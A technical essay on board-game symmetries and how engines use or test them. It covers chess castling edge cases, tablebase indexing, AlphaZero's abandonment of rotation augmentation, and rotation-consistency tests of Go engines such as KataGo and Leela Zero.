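| Transformation | White's pawns would move | White's king on e1 goes to | Guaranteed exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour swap | Down, as Black's pawns | e8, as Black's king | Always |
| Left-right reflection | Up | d1 | Without castling rights |
| Half-turn with colours exchanged | Down, as Black's pawns | d8, as Black's king | Without castling rights |
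| Top-bottom reflection | Down | e8 | Without castling rights or pawns |
| Half-turn | Down | d8 | Without castling rights or pawns |
| Quarter turn clockwise | Right | a4 | Without castling rights or pawns |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | Left | h5 | Without castling rights or pawns |
| Reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal | Right | a5 | Without castling rights or pawns |
| Reflection in the a8–h1 diagonal | Left | h4 | Without castling rights or pawns |

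When the conditions hold, the rules guarantee that the two positions have equal values (or opposite ones from White's side, if the colours change). Positions that don't meet the conditions can still have equal values by coincidence. For example, if White can give checkmate on the next move in both a position and its reflection, it doesn't matter that White can castle in only one of them. But a tester who can't evaluate the positions generally can't recognise these coincidences.

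Exact symmetries can also be combined. A position with pawns but no castling rights has four equivalent versions: the original, its left-right reflection, and the colour swaps of both. A position with neither pawns nor castling rights has up to sixteen, because each of the eight rotations and reflections has a colour-swapped partner. Kryukov lists all sixteen for a king and rook against a king on a four-by-four board.

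### A castling right that decides the game

Even with only four pieces on the board, a single castling right can be the difference between a win and a draw:

3k4/8/8/8/8/8/1r6/R3K3 w Q - 0 1

White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, Black has a king on d8 and a rook on b2, and it is White's move. The letter Q shows that White still has the right to castle queenside. Castling is legal here because the squares between king and rook are empty and Black attacks none of the squares that the king starts from, crosses or lands on. Black's rook attacks b1, but the rules still allow castling because only White's rook crosses that square.

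After castling, White's rook on d1 gives check along the d-file, and White's king on c1 attacks Black's undefended rook on b2. If Black's king moves out of check, White's king takes the rook. If Black's rook blocks on d2, White takes it there. Either way, White has a king and rook against a bare king, which is a routine win.

The left-right reflection is:

4k3/8/8/8/8/8/6r1/3K3R w - - 0 1

White's king is now on d1 and the rook on h1, while Black has a king on e8 and a rook on g2. White can't castle from d1 and has no other move that both gives check and attacks the rook. White's rook can check from e1 or h8, but Black's king steps away and the rook on g2 remains safe. Each side has one rook and neither can win the other's, so the position is a draw.

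On a scale from -1 to 1, a perfect engine would evaluate the first position at 1 and the second at 0. A tester who treated them as equivalent would record a gap of 1 and conclude that at least one evaluation was wrong by 0.5 or more, although both were correct. Filtering pairs through Stockfish, as Hu and colleagues did, would probably remove this pair, because Stockfish needs to search only a few moves ahead to find that White wins the rook. But unlike an exact symmetry, which follows from the rules alone, such a filter relies on an engine's evaluations.

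The same trick has decided real games. In *Castling in Chess*, Winter suggests calling it the "Thornton castling trap" after George Thornton, whose game against Boultbee appeared in the *Brooklyn Chess Chronicle* in 1884. Black's rook had captured a pawn on b2, and several exchanges later Thornton castled with check and Black resigned. Hermanis Matisons (Herman Mattison) won in the same way in 1926, one move after his opponent's rook captured on b2. These games show that castling rights can't be ignored in general, though not how much they matter in an average position.

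### How endgame tablebases use the exact symmetries

An endgame tablebase needs only one entry for two positions that are certain to have the same value. A mistaken assumption about symmetry would put wrong results into the table, so programmers must apply a symmetry only when its conditions hold.

The savings start with the kings. Two kings can stand on different squares in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways, but they can't stand next to each other. A king has three neighbouring squares if it is in one of the 4 corners, five if it is on one of the 24 other edge squares, and eight if it is on one of the 36 inner squares. That rules out

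4 × 3 + 24 × 5 + 36 × 8 = 420

placements and leaves 3,612.

Of the eight board symmetries, only the left-right reflection applies in endgames with pawns. It always moves a king to a different square, because no file is its own mirror image. The 3,612 legal placements of the two kings therefore form 1,806 mirror-image pairs, and an endgame table needs only one placement from each. *Space-efficient Indexing of Chess Endgame Tables* (Nalimov, Haworth and Heinz, 2000) describes how Nalimov's tables do this by confining the king of the side to move to files a to d. If that king is on files e to h, the program reflects the whole position before looking it up.

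Heinz's own tables use the same symmetry on a pawn. They keep all 3,612 king placements but confine one pawn to 24 of the 48 squares on which a pawn can stand. For a king and pawn against a king, both methods give the same number of combinations before any further savings:

1,806 × 48 = 3,612 × 24 = 86,688.

Nalimov and colleagues prefer to confine a king because the side to move always has exactly one. If they confined a rook in a position with two rooks, the program would also have to select which one to confine.

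Without pawns, all eight symmetries are available, but some groups of equivalent placements must have fewer than eight members, because dividing the 3,612 placements of the two kings by eight gives 451.5. For example, if both kings stand on the a1–h8 diagonal, reflection in that diagonal leaves both in place, so the eight symmetries produce only four different placements.

With Burnside's lemma, we can count the groups correctly by adding up how many placements each of the eight symmetries leaves unchanged and dividing the sum by eight. In a group of eight placements, only the symmetry that does nothing leaves each one unchanged, so the group contributes 8 × 1 = 8 to the sum. In a group of four, one diagonal reflection also leaves each placement unchanged, so the group contributes 4 × 2 = 8. Since every group contributes eight, dividing the sum by eight gives the number of groups.

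- The symmetry that does nothing leaves all 3,612 placements unchanged.
- The three other rotations leave no square in place, and neither do the left-right and top-bottom reflections, so these five contribute nothing.
- Each diagonal reflection leaves the eight squares of its diagonal in place. Two kings can occupy two of these squares in 8 × 7 = 56 ways, of which 14 put them next to each other, so 42 remain.

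The number of groups is therefore

(3,612 + 42 + 42) / 8 = 462.

*Tablebase suggestion*, a forum thread about indexing such tables, divides the 462 placements into 441 that every remaining symmetry changes and 21 with both kings on the main diagonal. This matches the original total, since 441 × 8 + 21 × 4 = 3,612.

To select one placement from each group, Nalimov's program confines the king of the side to move to the ten squares of the triangle with corners a1, d1 and d4. If this king is on the diagonal from a1 to d4, one reflection remains, and the program uses it to keep the other king on or below the long diagonal. Counting these placements directly also gives 462, with 339 for the six squares of the triangle off the diagonal and 123 for the four on it.

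A table for king, queen and rook against king would need 16,777,216 entries with White to move if each of the four pieces could stand on any of the 64 squares. Using the 462 king placements reduces this to 1,892,352. Nalimov's index needs only 1,500,276, mainly because it also leaves out many illegal positions in which the side not to move is in check.

The colour swap also saves space. When both sides have the same pieces, such as one rook each, the program computes only the positions with Black to move. If a user asks about a position with White to move, the program swaps the colours and looks up the result. This works with or without pawns.

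Nalimov's tables store positions with a possible en passant capture in a separate part of the index. This part is small because the pawn that has just advanced and the pawn that can capture it must stand side by side on a particular rank. With one pawn each, that leaves 14 placements of the two pawns instead of 48 × 47 = 2,256. The squares that the advancing pawn left and crossed must also be empty.

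The tables leave out castling rights. Players rarely have them when so few pieces remain, and positions with them would not fit into the main index. A white king that can castle stands on e1, so confining it to files a to d would mean reflecting it to d1, where the right no longer exists. Nalimov and colleagues explain that further parts of the index could hold these positions. Four castling rights and one en passant capture, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, with one part of the index for each. All but one of these parts would be relatively small, because each right fixes at least one piece in place. They knew of only one program, RETRO, from 1989, that had generated tables with both castling and en passant.

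A tester therefore can't look up the rook endgame above with castling in a standard tablebase. The tablebase includes the same four pieces on the same squares only without the castling right, and that version is a draw.

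## Why AlphaZero stopped using symmetry

Tablebase programmers use a symmetry wherever its conditions hold. DeepMind designed AlphaZero to use no rotated or reflected copies of positions, even in Go, where all eight symmetries are exact. Its earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had used them in both training and search. Silver and colleagues explain that the rules of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are asymmetric, so a method meant for all three games can't assume symmetries. They are right about most rotations and reflections, but left-right symmetry holds in chess once castling rights are gone, and in shogi throughout the game.

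### How AlphaGo Zero used rotations and reflections

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the program stored each position with the share of search visits each move received and the eventual winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the visit shares and the winner from the position.

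AlphaGo Zero's developers enlarged its training data with rotated and reflected copies of every position. Each copy rotates or reflects the current board, the seven earlier boards that the network also receives, and the share of search visits each move received, but keeps the same winner. Making copies takes far less computation than playing more games, because AlphaGo Zero searched for about 0.4 seconds to choose each move, while making a copy only requires rearranging numbers.

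Eight copies of a position are less informative than eight new positions, however. If a player lost a won game through a late blunder, all eight copies of an earlier position carry the same misleading result. AlphaGo Zero's training also didn't use every copy. In its three-day run, it played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 examples, or about 1.4 billion examples. If a game lasts around 200 moves, those games contained about a billion positions, so training used each one about one and a half times on average. The main benefit was that a pattern that came up in one corner could also train the network to recognise it in the other three.

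The other use came during search. Whenever the search reached a new position s, the program picked one of the eight transformations at random, called d here, and ran the network f on the transformed board:

(d(p), v) = f(d(s))

Here v is the evaluation and d(p) holds the move probabilities for the turned board. The program turned these probabilities back to obtain p. It evaluated each new position only once, instead of averaging eight evaluations of it. The search averaged evaluations across the many positions it examined beyond each move.

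Suppose the network overrates Black by 0.4 when a certain shape is in the lower-left corner, but judges the shape correctly in the other three corners. If the shape stays in the lower left throughout a search and the orientation is fixed, every evaluation is 0.4 too high for Black, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error. With random orientations, the shape lands in the lower left in two of the eight orientations, so the average error falls to 0.1. If the network also underrated Black by 0.4 when the shape was in the upper right, the errors would cancel out. Random orientations would not reduce an error that is the same in all four corners.

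Both methods are safe in Go because a position and its rotated copy have the same value. The result stored with a position also holds for its copies, and a perfect network would return the same evaluation whichever orientation the program picked.

### What an upside-down pawn would teach

In chess, the same copies would add false examples. In the earlier position, White is to move and has a king on h1 and a pawn on a7 against a lone king on d4. White wins, so the training example has the result 1. The top-bottom reflection puts the pawn on a2 and is a draw, but the copy would still have the result 1.

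AlphaZero's training minimises the squared difference between the network's evaluation and the result. If a fraction q of the examples of the drawn position are false wins and the rest are correct draws, the evaluation that minimises the total error is their average, q. With equal numbers of each, the network would learn to evaluate a drawn position at 0.5. Copies of the drawn position would likewise mislabel the won position as a draw, pulling its evaluation down towards 0.5.

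The move probabilities would be wrong too. White's winning move from a7 to a8 would become a move from a2 to a1, which is illegal because pawns can't move backwards. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero before it searches, so this part of the example would train the network to favour a move it could never play.

Of the eight versions of this position, only the original and the left-right reflection, with the pawn on a7 or h7, would have the right result. Two more put the pawn on a2 or h2 and would have the wrong result. The other four put it on b1, g1, b8 or g8, where no pawn can stand. A pawn nearer the middle of the board, such as on d4, lands on a possible square in all eight versions, so quarter turns would also produce possible positions with the wrong result.

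Random orientations during search would cause errors even if the network were perfect. When the search reached the won position, the program might turn the board upside down before evaluating it, and the network would correctly return 0 for the flipped position, which is a draw.

If training pulled the evaluations of both positions to 0.5, each would be wrong by 0.5, but a top-bottom check would find no gap between them. A tester who didn't know when a symmetry holds could miss the error.

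### The cost in Go

None of these problems arises in Go, but AlphaZero dropped both uses of symmetry there too. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists this as one of two main differences between AlphaZero's Go training and AlphaGo Zero's. The other is that AlphaZero updated a single network continually, while AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it beat the current best one by a clear margin.

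The change fits DeepMind's aim for AlphaZero, which was to use one method with nearly the same settings for all three games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues had listed the symmetries of Go among the few pieces of knowledge that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game.

In a 100-game match described in the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. It won 31 games as White and 29 as Black, with a minute per move for each program. A score of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points, though with only 100 games the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The match can't isolate the effect of symmetry, because AlphaZero also trained on more data:

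| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero, 2017 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated and reflected training copies | Yes | No |
| Random orientation during search | Yes | No |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Search simulations per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training examples processed | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Training time | About 72 hours | 34 hours |

AlphaZero played more than four times as many training games as the version of AlphaGo Zero it faced, and used about twice as much search in total if the games were of similar length. It finished training sooner because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated its games. DeepMind had also trained a larger, stronger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games, but AlphaZero didn't face that version, and Silver and colleagues write that they did not try to reproduce that training effort.

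The final version of the AlphaZero paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, gives a similar match score of 61%. Its supplement includes a more direct test, comparing AlphaZero with a version that used symmetry in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Without symmetric copies, each game supplied only an eighth as many training positions, so AlphaZero took about eight times as long to complete the same number of training steps. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* page, which accompanied the paper, gives the training time for Go as about 13 days. At that ratio, the version with symmetry would have taken about 39 hours.

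The preprint's figure of 34 hours doesn't fit this well, since it too describes training without symmetry. Both accounts give 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi, so only the Go figure changed. The time AlphaZero took to overtake the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 also rose, from 8 hours in the preprint to 30 hours according to Google DeepMind (2018). The direct comparison in the later paper is therefore better evidence of the extra computing time needed without symmetry than the preprint's training time. It suggests that AlphaZero needed much more computing time in Go but still reached AlphaGo Zero's strength.

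### The symmetry that AlphaZero kept

AlphaZero still used one kind of symmetry, the exchange of the two players. AlphaGo Zero's network received the stones as the current player's and the opponent's instead of as black and white. In Go, only the komi breaks this symmetry, and the stones don't show which player receives it, so the network also received a grid giving the colour of the player to move.

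AlphaZero treats chess and shogi the same way. Its chess network receives the current player's pieces first, then the opponent's, with the castling rights in the same order, and the program orients the board to the current player's side. If it does this by reflecting the board top to bottom when Black is to move, a position and its colour swap give the network the same input except for the grid that marks the player's colour. What the network learns about attacking with White then largely carries over to Black, without extra copies of the training positions. But the network can still evaluate the two positions differently because of that grid.

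If the program uses a half-turn instead, the two kings start on different files, and the network has to learn castling separately for each colour. The half-turn doesn't cause this problem in shogi.

### How asymmetric shogi is

Silver and colleagues give two examples of asymmetry, both from chess: pawns only move forward, and castling differs between the kingside and the queenside. Shogi also has pieces that only move forward, but it has no castling.

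| Piece | Move | After promotion | Does the unpromoted move depend on which way is forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | One step in any direction | Does not promote | No |
| Rook | Any distance along a rank or file | Can also step one square diagonally | No |
| Bishop | Any distance diagonally | Can also step one square along a rank or file | No |
| Gold general | One step in any direction except diagonally backwards | Does not promote | Yes |
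| Silver general | One step diagonally or straight forward | Moves as a gold general | Yes |
| Knight | A jump two ranks forward and one file to either side | Moves as a gold general | Yes |
| Lance | Any distance straight forward | Moves as a gold general | Yes |
| Pawn | One step straight forward | Moves as a gold general | Yes |

In shogi, every piece that can move to the left can make the mirror-image move to the right, both before and after promotion, so left-right reflection preserves all the moves. The shogi knight, for example, has only two possible jumps, and the reflection swaps them.

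Promotion depends only on rank. A piece can promote when it enters, leaves or moves within the three ranks farthest from its owner, and it must promote if it would otherwise have no further moves. The reflection keeps every square on its rank, so it doesn't change when a piece can or must promote.

A player can also use a turn to drop a captured piece on an empty square as their own. Captured pieces waiting beside the board have no location, so the reflection leaves them alone. The rules restrict drops in three ways:

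- Players can't drop a piece where it could never move again. This rules out the last rank for pawns and lances, and the last two ranks for knights.
- Players can't drop a pawn on a file where they already have an unpromoted one.
- Players can't give immediate checkmate by dropping a pawn.

Left-right reflection preserves ranks, maps each file onto a whole file, and turns checkmates into checkmates, so a drop in shogi is legal exactly when its mirror image is. The repetition rules compare whole positions, so they also carry over if the history is reflected too. The reflection is therefore an exact symmetry in every shogi state, unlike in chess, where it depends on castling rights.

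The starting position is not symmetric, however. Each player's back rank reads the same in both directions, with the king in the middle, but on the second rank the bishop starts on the player's left and the rook on the right, so the reflection swaps them. This doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't use the starting position.

The asymmetric setup might still make the copies less useful. Go starts from an empty board, so an engine that treats all corners alike is just as likely to reach a position as its rotated copy. A shogi engine may rarely reach the mirror image of a common position, because it would first have to move the rook and bishop across the board. The mirrored copy has the correct result, but it trains the network on a less common position.

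Rotating the shogi board by a half-turn and exchanging the sides is also an exact symmetry. It reverses the forward direction and gives each player the other's pieces and promotion zone. Each player's bishop and rook move to where the opponent's start, so the opening arrangement stays the same and only the player to move changes. Combining this symmetry with the left-right reflection gives a top-bottom reflection with sides exchanged, which is also exact.

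The other reflections and rotations that leave the sides unchanged aren't valid symmetries, because they turn forward moves into backward or sideways ones. In chess they become exact symmetries once no pawns or castling rights remain. This never happens in shogi, because captured pieces change sides instead of leaving the game, so all 18 pawns and 4 gold generals are always on the board or in a player's hand.

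### What the general policy gave up

AlphaZero presented the board from the current player's side, which already captured most of the benefit of swapping the players. It gave up the rotated and reflected copies of positions, which don't swap the players.

| Game | Exact copies that leave the sides unchanged | Versions of each position, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| Go | All rotations and reflections | Up to eight |
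| Chess, with castling rights | None guaranteed | One |
| Chess, with pawns but no castling rights | Left-right reflection | Two |
| Chess, with neither | All rotations and reflections | Up to eight |
| Shogi | Left-right reflection | Up to two |

AlphaZero therefore gave up the most in Go, though "asymmetric" described Go least accurately. In shogi, it could have doubled its training positions with almost no extra work. In chess, it could have done the same once both players had lost their castling rights. This would have taken slightly more code than in Go, because AlphaZero represents a chess or shogi move by its starting square and direction, so a reflection has to swap left and right in the directions as well as on the board.

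Doubling the data might not have made AlphaZero much stronger. After 12 hours of training without the extra data, AlphaZero beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. This shows that AlphaZero did not need the extra data to reach that level, but it does not show how much sooner AlphaZero would have reached it with that data.

### Bringing symmetry back selectively

Later researchers looked for ways to exploit symmetry without storing every copy. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, keep only the copy that the network handles least consistently. Their method, VISA (value-informed symmetric augmentation), transforms each position s in several ways, runs the network on every version, and picks the transformation σ with the largest value of

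(v(s) − v(σ(s)))²

It then adds the original and this one copy to the training data. In effect, it runs a consistency check on every position and trains on the worst failure.

Grupen and colleagues tested VISA on tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four, for which programs can calculate exact values. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play perfectly but still misjudged many positions, especially those that rarely or never came up in training, and search hid these mistakes. The researchers combined VISA with a second change, in which the program sometimes chose moves by the network's evaluations instead of by search. Together, the two changes left only 0.6% of tic-tac-toe positions with a squared error above 3, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. The maximum is 4, when the network evaluates a won position as a certain loss. VISA alone also reduced the number of large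 errors.

For the larger games, the test positions were endgames that AlphaZero had evaluated badly. On these, the combined method cut the average squared error from 2.63 to 1.20 in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Choosing positions this way somewhat favours the combined method. The result for standard tic-tac-toe doesn't have this problem, because it covers every legal position.

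VISA depends heavily on using only exact symmetries. If a transformation isn't an exact symmetry, the transformed position often has a different value from the original. A network that evaluates both correctly will then show a large gap, and VISA will pick the transformed position for training. In Connect Four, for example, pieces fall to the bottom of the board, so reflecting a position left to right is an exact symmetry but turning it upside down is not.

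*Switchable Lightweight Anti-Symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (Suen and Alonso, 2023) describes a method that needs no copies. SLAP generates all eight versions of a position, writes each as a list of numbers, and always gives the network the version whose list ranks highest. It then converts the network's move probabilities back to the original orientation. Nalimov's endgame tables use the same principle, moving a king into one part of the board before looking up a position.

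Suen and Alonso tested SLAP on Gomoku (five in a row) on an eight-by-eight board. On artificial positions, a network with SLAP reached two target levels of error 83% faster on average than a network trained on all eight copies of each position, and it used an eighth as many examples. With only about 2,500 positions, however, the SLAP network failed to learn, while the other network still succeeded.

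SLAP's speed advantage didn't carry over to learning by self-play. The best SLAP program won 26 of 30 test games and the best program with ordinary copies won 28, a difference chance could easily explain. SLAP took 3,000 training games to first reach a winning rate of about 87%, compared with 1,250 for the program with ordinary copies. Suen and Alonso suggest that the settings may have suited SLAP poorly, and that network training took only 1% to 2% of the total time, so speeding it up could save little.

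SLAP makes a network's evaluations exactly symmetric, because all eight rotations and reflections of a position give the network the same input. A rotation test on such an engine would always find no difference, however wrong its evaluations were.

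## How Go engines respond to rotated and reflected positions

Unlike SLAP, KataGo and Leela Zero (an open-source Go engine that follows AlphaGo Zero's method) do not turn every position to a standard orientation. Their networks receive a position and its rotated copy as different inputs and can evaluate them differently, even though the rules guarantee equal values. In one position from *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* (2020), a forum discussion, Leela Zero's network put White's winning chances at 62% in one orientation and 80% in another. Players rarely see such differences because the engine picks among the eight orientations at random during search, which mixes their evaluations.

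### Why training leaves a network asymmetric

Most Go networks are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the board. At each point, a three-by-three filter multiplies the inputs at that point and its eight neighbours by nine weights and adds the results. A filter with a weight of 1 for the left-hand neighbour and 0 for everything else outputs 1 at any point with a stone to its left. After a left-right reflection, the stone is to the right of the corresponding point, and the filter outputs 0 there.

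A network with a left-facing filter can still be symmetric if it has a matching right-facing filter and its later layers treat the two alike, but the design doesn't require this. If the later layers multiply one filter's output by 1.0 and the other's by 0.9, a reflection can change the evaluation. Leela Zero's final layers can also cause asymmetry. In the engine's source code (Pascutto and contributors, 2017), these layers have separate weights for every point on the board, so the same shape can count for more in one corner than in another.

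Symmetry augmentation reduces these differences. All eight copies of a position have the same target, so a network that fitted the targets perfectly would be symmetric. Real training starts from random, asymmetric weights and never achieves a perfect fit. Wu, KataGo's creator, adds in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* that the orientations of each position appear in a random order during training, so the network learns them at different times. In Wu's experience, the eight evaluations usually agree more closely on positions that the network handles well, so their disagreement is a crude sign of the network's uncertainty.

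Designers can also build the symmetry into the network. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) describes a network in which every filter is symmetric. In a three-by-three filter, this makes the four corner weights equal and the four edge weights equal, leaving three free weights instead of nine. The purpose was to save time, because training already took four days and would have taken almost a month with eight times as much data.

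Wu thinks symmetric filters work worse than augmentation. A network might count a group's liberties by checking each of four directions separately and adding up the results, but a symmetric filter can't check only one direction. More flexible designs allow one-directional filters as long as the network also contains all their rotated and reflected versions. Wu considers these designs inferior to augmentation too, partly because they waste capacity on copies of filters that would have been symmetric anyway. Wu gives reasons for these views but no measurements.

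### Running the test by hand

KataGo lets users query its network without search. According to KataGo's *GTP Extensions*, the command `kata-raw-nn` with a number from 0 to 7 evaluates the current position in one orientation, and `kata-raw-nn all` does so in all eight. Each evaluation gives the probabilities that White wins and loses, White's expected lead in points, a probability for every move, and the expected owner of every intersection.

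KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation recommends entering the position as a sequence of moves, not just as an arrangement of stones, because the network may take the earlier moves into account.

Win probabilities and leads are single numbers, so the tester can compare them directly. Move probabilities and ownership refer to points on the board, so the tester must first check whether the program has already mapped them back to the original orientation. KataGo can mark illegal moves, including those on occupied points, as "NAN". If these marks match the original position's stones in all eight outputs, the program has mapped the results back. Otherwise, the tester must do so.

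The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest win probabilities across orientations. For the moves, a simple check is whether the network's first choice stays the same. A fuller comparison adds up the absolute differences in probability between corresponding moves in two orientations and halves the total. This gives the share of probability that shifts from some moves to others.

If an engine offers no such command, the tester has to rotate every move of the game, turn off random orientations and clear any stored evaluations. In the early opening, Pascutto's code reuses a position's stored evaluation for its rotated and reflected copies. A tester who entered a position and then its copy could therefore get the same number twice and wrongly conclude that the network was consistent.

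### How far the eight evaluations differ

The position mentioned at the start is a fight in which Black threatens to capture some white stones. A player posting as xela ran Leela Zero's network 258 on it in all eight orientations. The table gives White's winning chances and the probabilities of White's three main replies, with the moves converted back to the original orientation.

| Orientation | White's winning chances | H18 | O19 | J17 |
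|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 56.0% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 32.7% | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 46.7% | 31.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 51.5% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 68.3% | 64.6% | 21.3% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 23.1% | 9.8% |

The gap is 17.9 percentage points, so at least one evaluation is wrong by about 9 points or more. The network's top move is H18 in seven orientations and O19 in the other. About a third of the probability shifts to different moves between orientations 1 and 2. This position is probably not typical, since xela had already called it unclear and expected the orientations to agree much better on clear-cut ones.

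The differences are smaller in a KataGo test log of 10-visit searches by a small network, with random orientations turned off. The engine gave Black a 46.0% chance of winning on an empty board 13 points wide and 7 high, and 47.1% on the same board turned sideways. This is fairly close agreement, since according to KataGo's documentation its official networks had not trained on non-square boards. Searching the sideways board for 20 visits instead of 10 changed the evaluation by about as much, to 48.2%.

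A single symmetric position can also reveal an inconsistency. After Black opens at D4, reflecting the board in the diagonal through that point changes nothing, so White's possible replies come in mirror-image pairs, and the two moves in each pair should have the same probability. In the log, the network gave 13.6% to R4 and 10.9% to its mirror image, D17, and 13.6% to R16 and 11.0% to its mirror image, Q17.

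In *Minor AI Bug*, a player on the Online-Go forum reports a similar mismatch in a Leela Zero game review, where the scores for two pairs of mirror-image moves differed by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. These differences don't prove that the network was asymmetric, because it also receives earlier boards as input. Players place their stones one at a time, so the history was asymmetric even though the final position was symmetric.

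The same player suggested rotating more complicated positions and measuring how much the evaluations change. Nobody in the discussion reported doing so, and there seems to be no large published test of this kind for any superhuman Go engine. The available figures come from a handful of positions, too few to show how much the evaluations usually change.

### What averaging over orientations gains

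An engine could evaluate each position in all eight orientations and average the results. Let f₁ to f₈ be the eight evaluations, f̄ their average and v the value they should all have. Then

mean of (fᵢ − v)² = (f̄ − v)² + mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The left side is the expected squared error of the estimate from a randomly chosen orientation. The first term on the right is the squared error of the average estimate. Averaging therefore removes the last term, which measures how much the estimates vary across orientations, and leaves the error they share.

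In the Leela Zero position, the evaluations average 72.9% and typically differ from that average by about 6 points. Averaging them would remove almost all of the error if the correct figure were 73%, but would reduce the typical error only from 23.6 points to 22.9 if it were 50%.

Averaging a network's evaluations over all eight rotations and reflections of a position takes eight network evaluations. Pascutto's code includes an averaging mode, but during play the engine evaluates each new position in one random orientation, as AlphaGo Zero did. In the time needed to average one position, the engine can evaluate eight different positions, so the search still mixes orientations and also examines more continuations. For the same computing time, averaging makes an engine stronger only if the more accurate evaluations help more than the extra search would have.

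### What a test of the whole engine measures

A rotation test of the whole engine is almost useless for finding asymmetry in the network if the engine chooses a random orientation each time the network evaluates a position. A position and its rotated copy have the same eight rotations and reflections, so the engine is equally likely to produce any given evaluation whichever version the tester enters. The same applies to every later position in the search. If nothing else in the engine depends on orientation, comparing a position with its rotated copy is no different from analysing the same position twice.

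Analysing the same position twice can give different results. Another player in the forum discussion ran Leela Zero six times on the fight described above, with 340 to 400 visits each time. The evaluations and the distribution of visits among the moves differed noticeably between runs. Xela thought three of the runs could be matched to particular orientations in the table. Random orientations may not explain all the variation, because the order in which parallel threads finish also affects the search.

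More search usually shrinks the differences. If an engine averaged 100 independent evaluations that typically varied by 6 points, the average would vary by only about 0.6. A real search is less reliable because its early evaluations influence which moves it examines further. In a position from an 1861 game, Leela Zero normally chose a move it rated at 41%, although it rated another move at 46% once that move had been played. Whether it found the better move after about half a million visits depended on the random seed, which determines its random choices.

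Search can also hide errors in a network that uses no random orientations, as it did when Grupen and colleagues tested AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe. The network's failure to generalise to unfamiliar positions produced an average squared error of 1.44 out of a possible 4. In some positions, it favoured the winning move but evaluated the position as lost. A version that started its training games from random positions made none of the largest errors, which suggests that a lack of experience caused them.

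To find such positions in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move that its search rated least likely. They collected endgames where the squared error was above 1, which gave them 10,241 positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Three separately trained networks all misjudged the four-by-four positions. These games are far simpler than Go and the networks were small, but the method suggests where to test a Go network. Positions from strong games resemble its training data, so a tester should also include unusual ones.

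### Errors that all eight orientations share

KataGo can fail to detect that its opponent is about to capture a group of its stones that forms a closed loop around enemy stones. This is its best-known weakness, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack that exploits it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% until one or two moves before it loses the stones.

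Nobody appears to have published KataGo's evaluations of such a position in all eight orientations, although `kata-raw-nn all` would produce them. The 99% figure strongly suggests that all eight are wrong. KataGo uses random orientations by default, so in a long search each one supplies about an eighth of the evaluations. If seven orientations gave 100%, the eighth would have to average at least 92% to keep the overall figure at 99%. This calculation is rough because search visits some positions more than others, but if the network's evaluation in even one orientation reflected the danger, it would probably lower the overall figure well before the capture.

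If KataGo's evaluations of the rotated and reflected versions of a position all fell between 92% and 100%, they would differ by at most 8 points, so the check could prove an error of at most 4 points. If KataGo is losing, the true error is more than 90 points.

*Vision transformer*, a page by researchers who study these attacks, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as other engines with the same weakness. The researchers also trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on convolution, and it was vulnerable too. An accidental asymmetry in one network's weights is unlikely to explain the same mistake in so many others. More plausibly, the engines make it because these loops rarely occur in self-play training. Symmetry augmentation can't supply the missing examples, because rotating a game without a loop produces another game without one.

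Since December 2022, Wu has therefore started about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions where the attack is already under way. *Early adversarial training* reports that the resulting networks can beat the original attacking program but lost to a version that the researchers trained further.

KataGo's small-board opening books store rotated and reflected positions as a single entry, so they pass every symmetry check, but they have still contained errors. The February 2026 update to the 9-by-9 books corrected blind spots and changed the evaluations of some openings from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse.

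## Chess engines that have symmetries built in

Like the Gomoku method SLAP, Stockfish turns every position to a standard orientation before its neural network evaluates it. A position, its colour swap and its left-right reflection all produce the same input. The network therefore evaluates a position and its reflection identically, even when castling rights make their actual values different.

### The half-turn that came from shogi

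Yu Nasu introduced NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), the type of network Stockfish uses, for shogi in 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Hisayori Noda added it to Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. It became part of the official engine on 6 August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced.

The program describes each position to the network twice, once from each player's side. Each input stands for a combination such as "own king on g1, enemy knight on f5". There were 64 squares for the player's own king and 640 combinations of type, colour and square for a non-king piece. With one more input per king square, left over from shogi's piece drops, each view had 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs.

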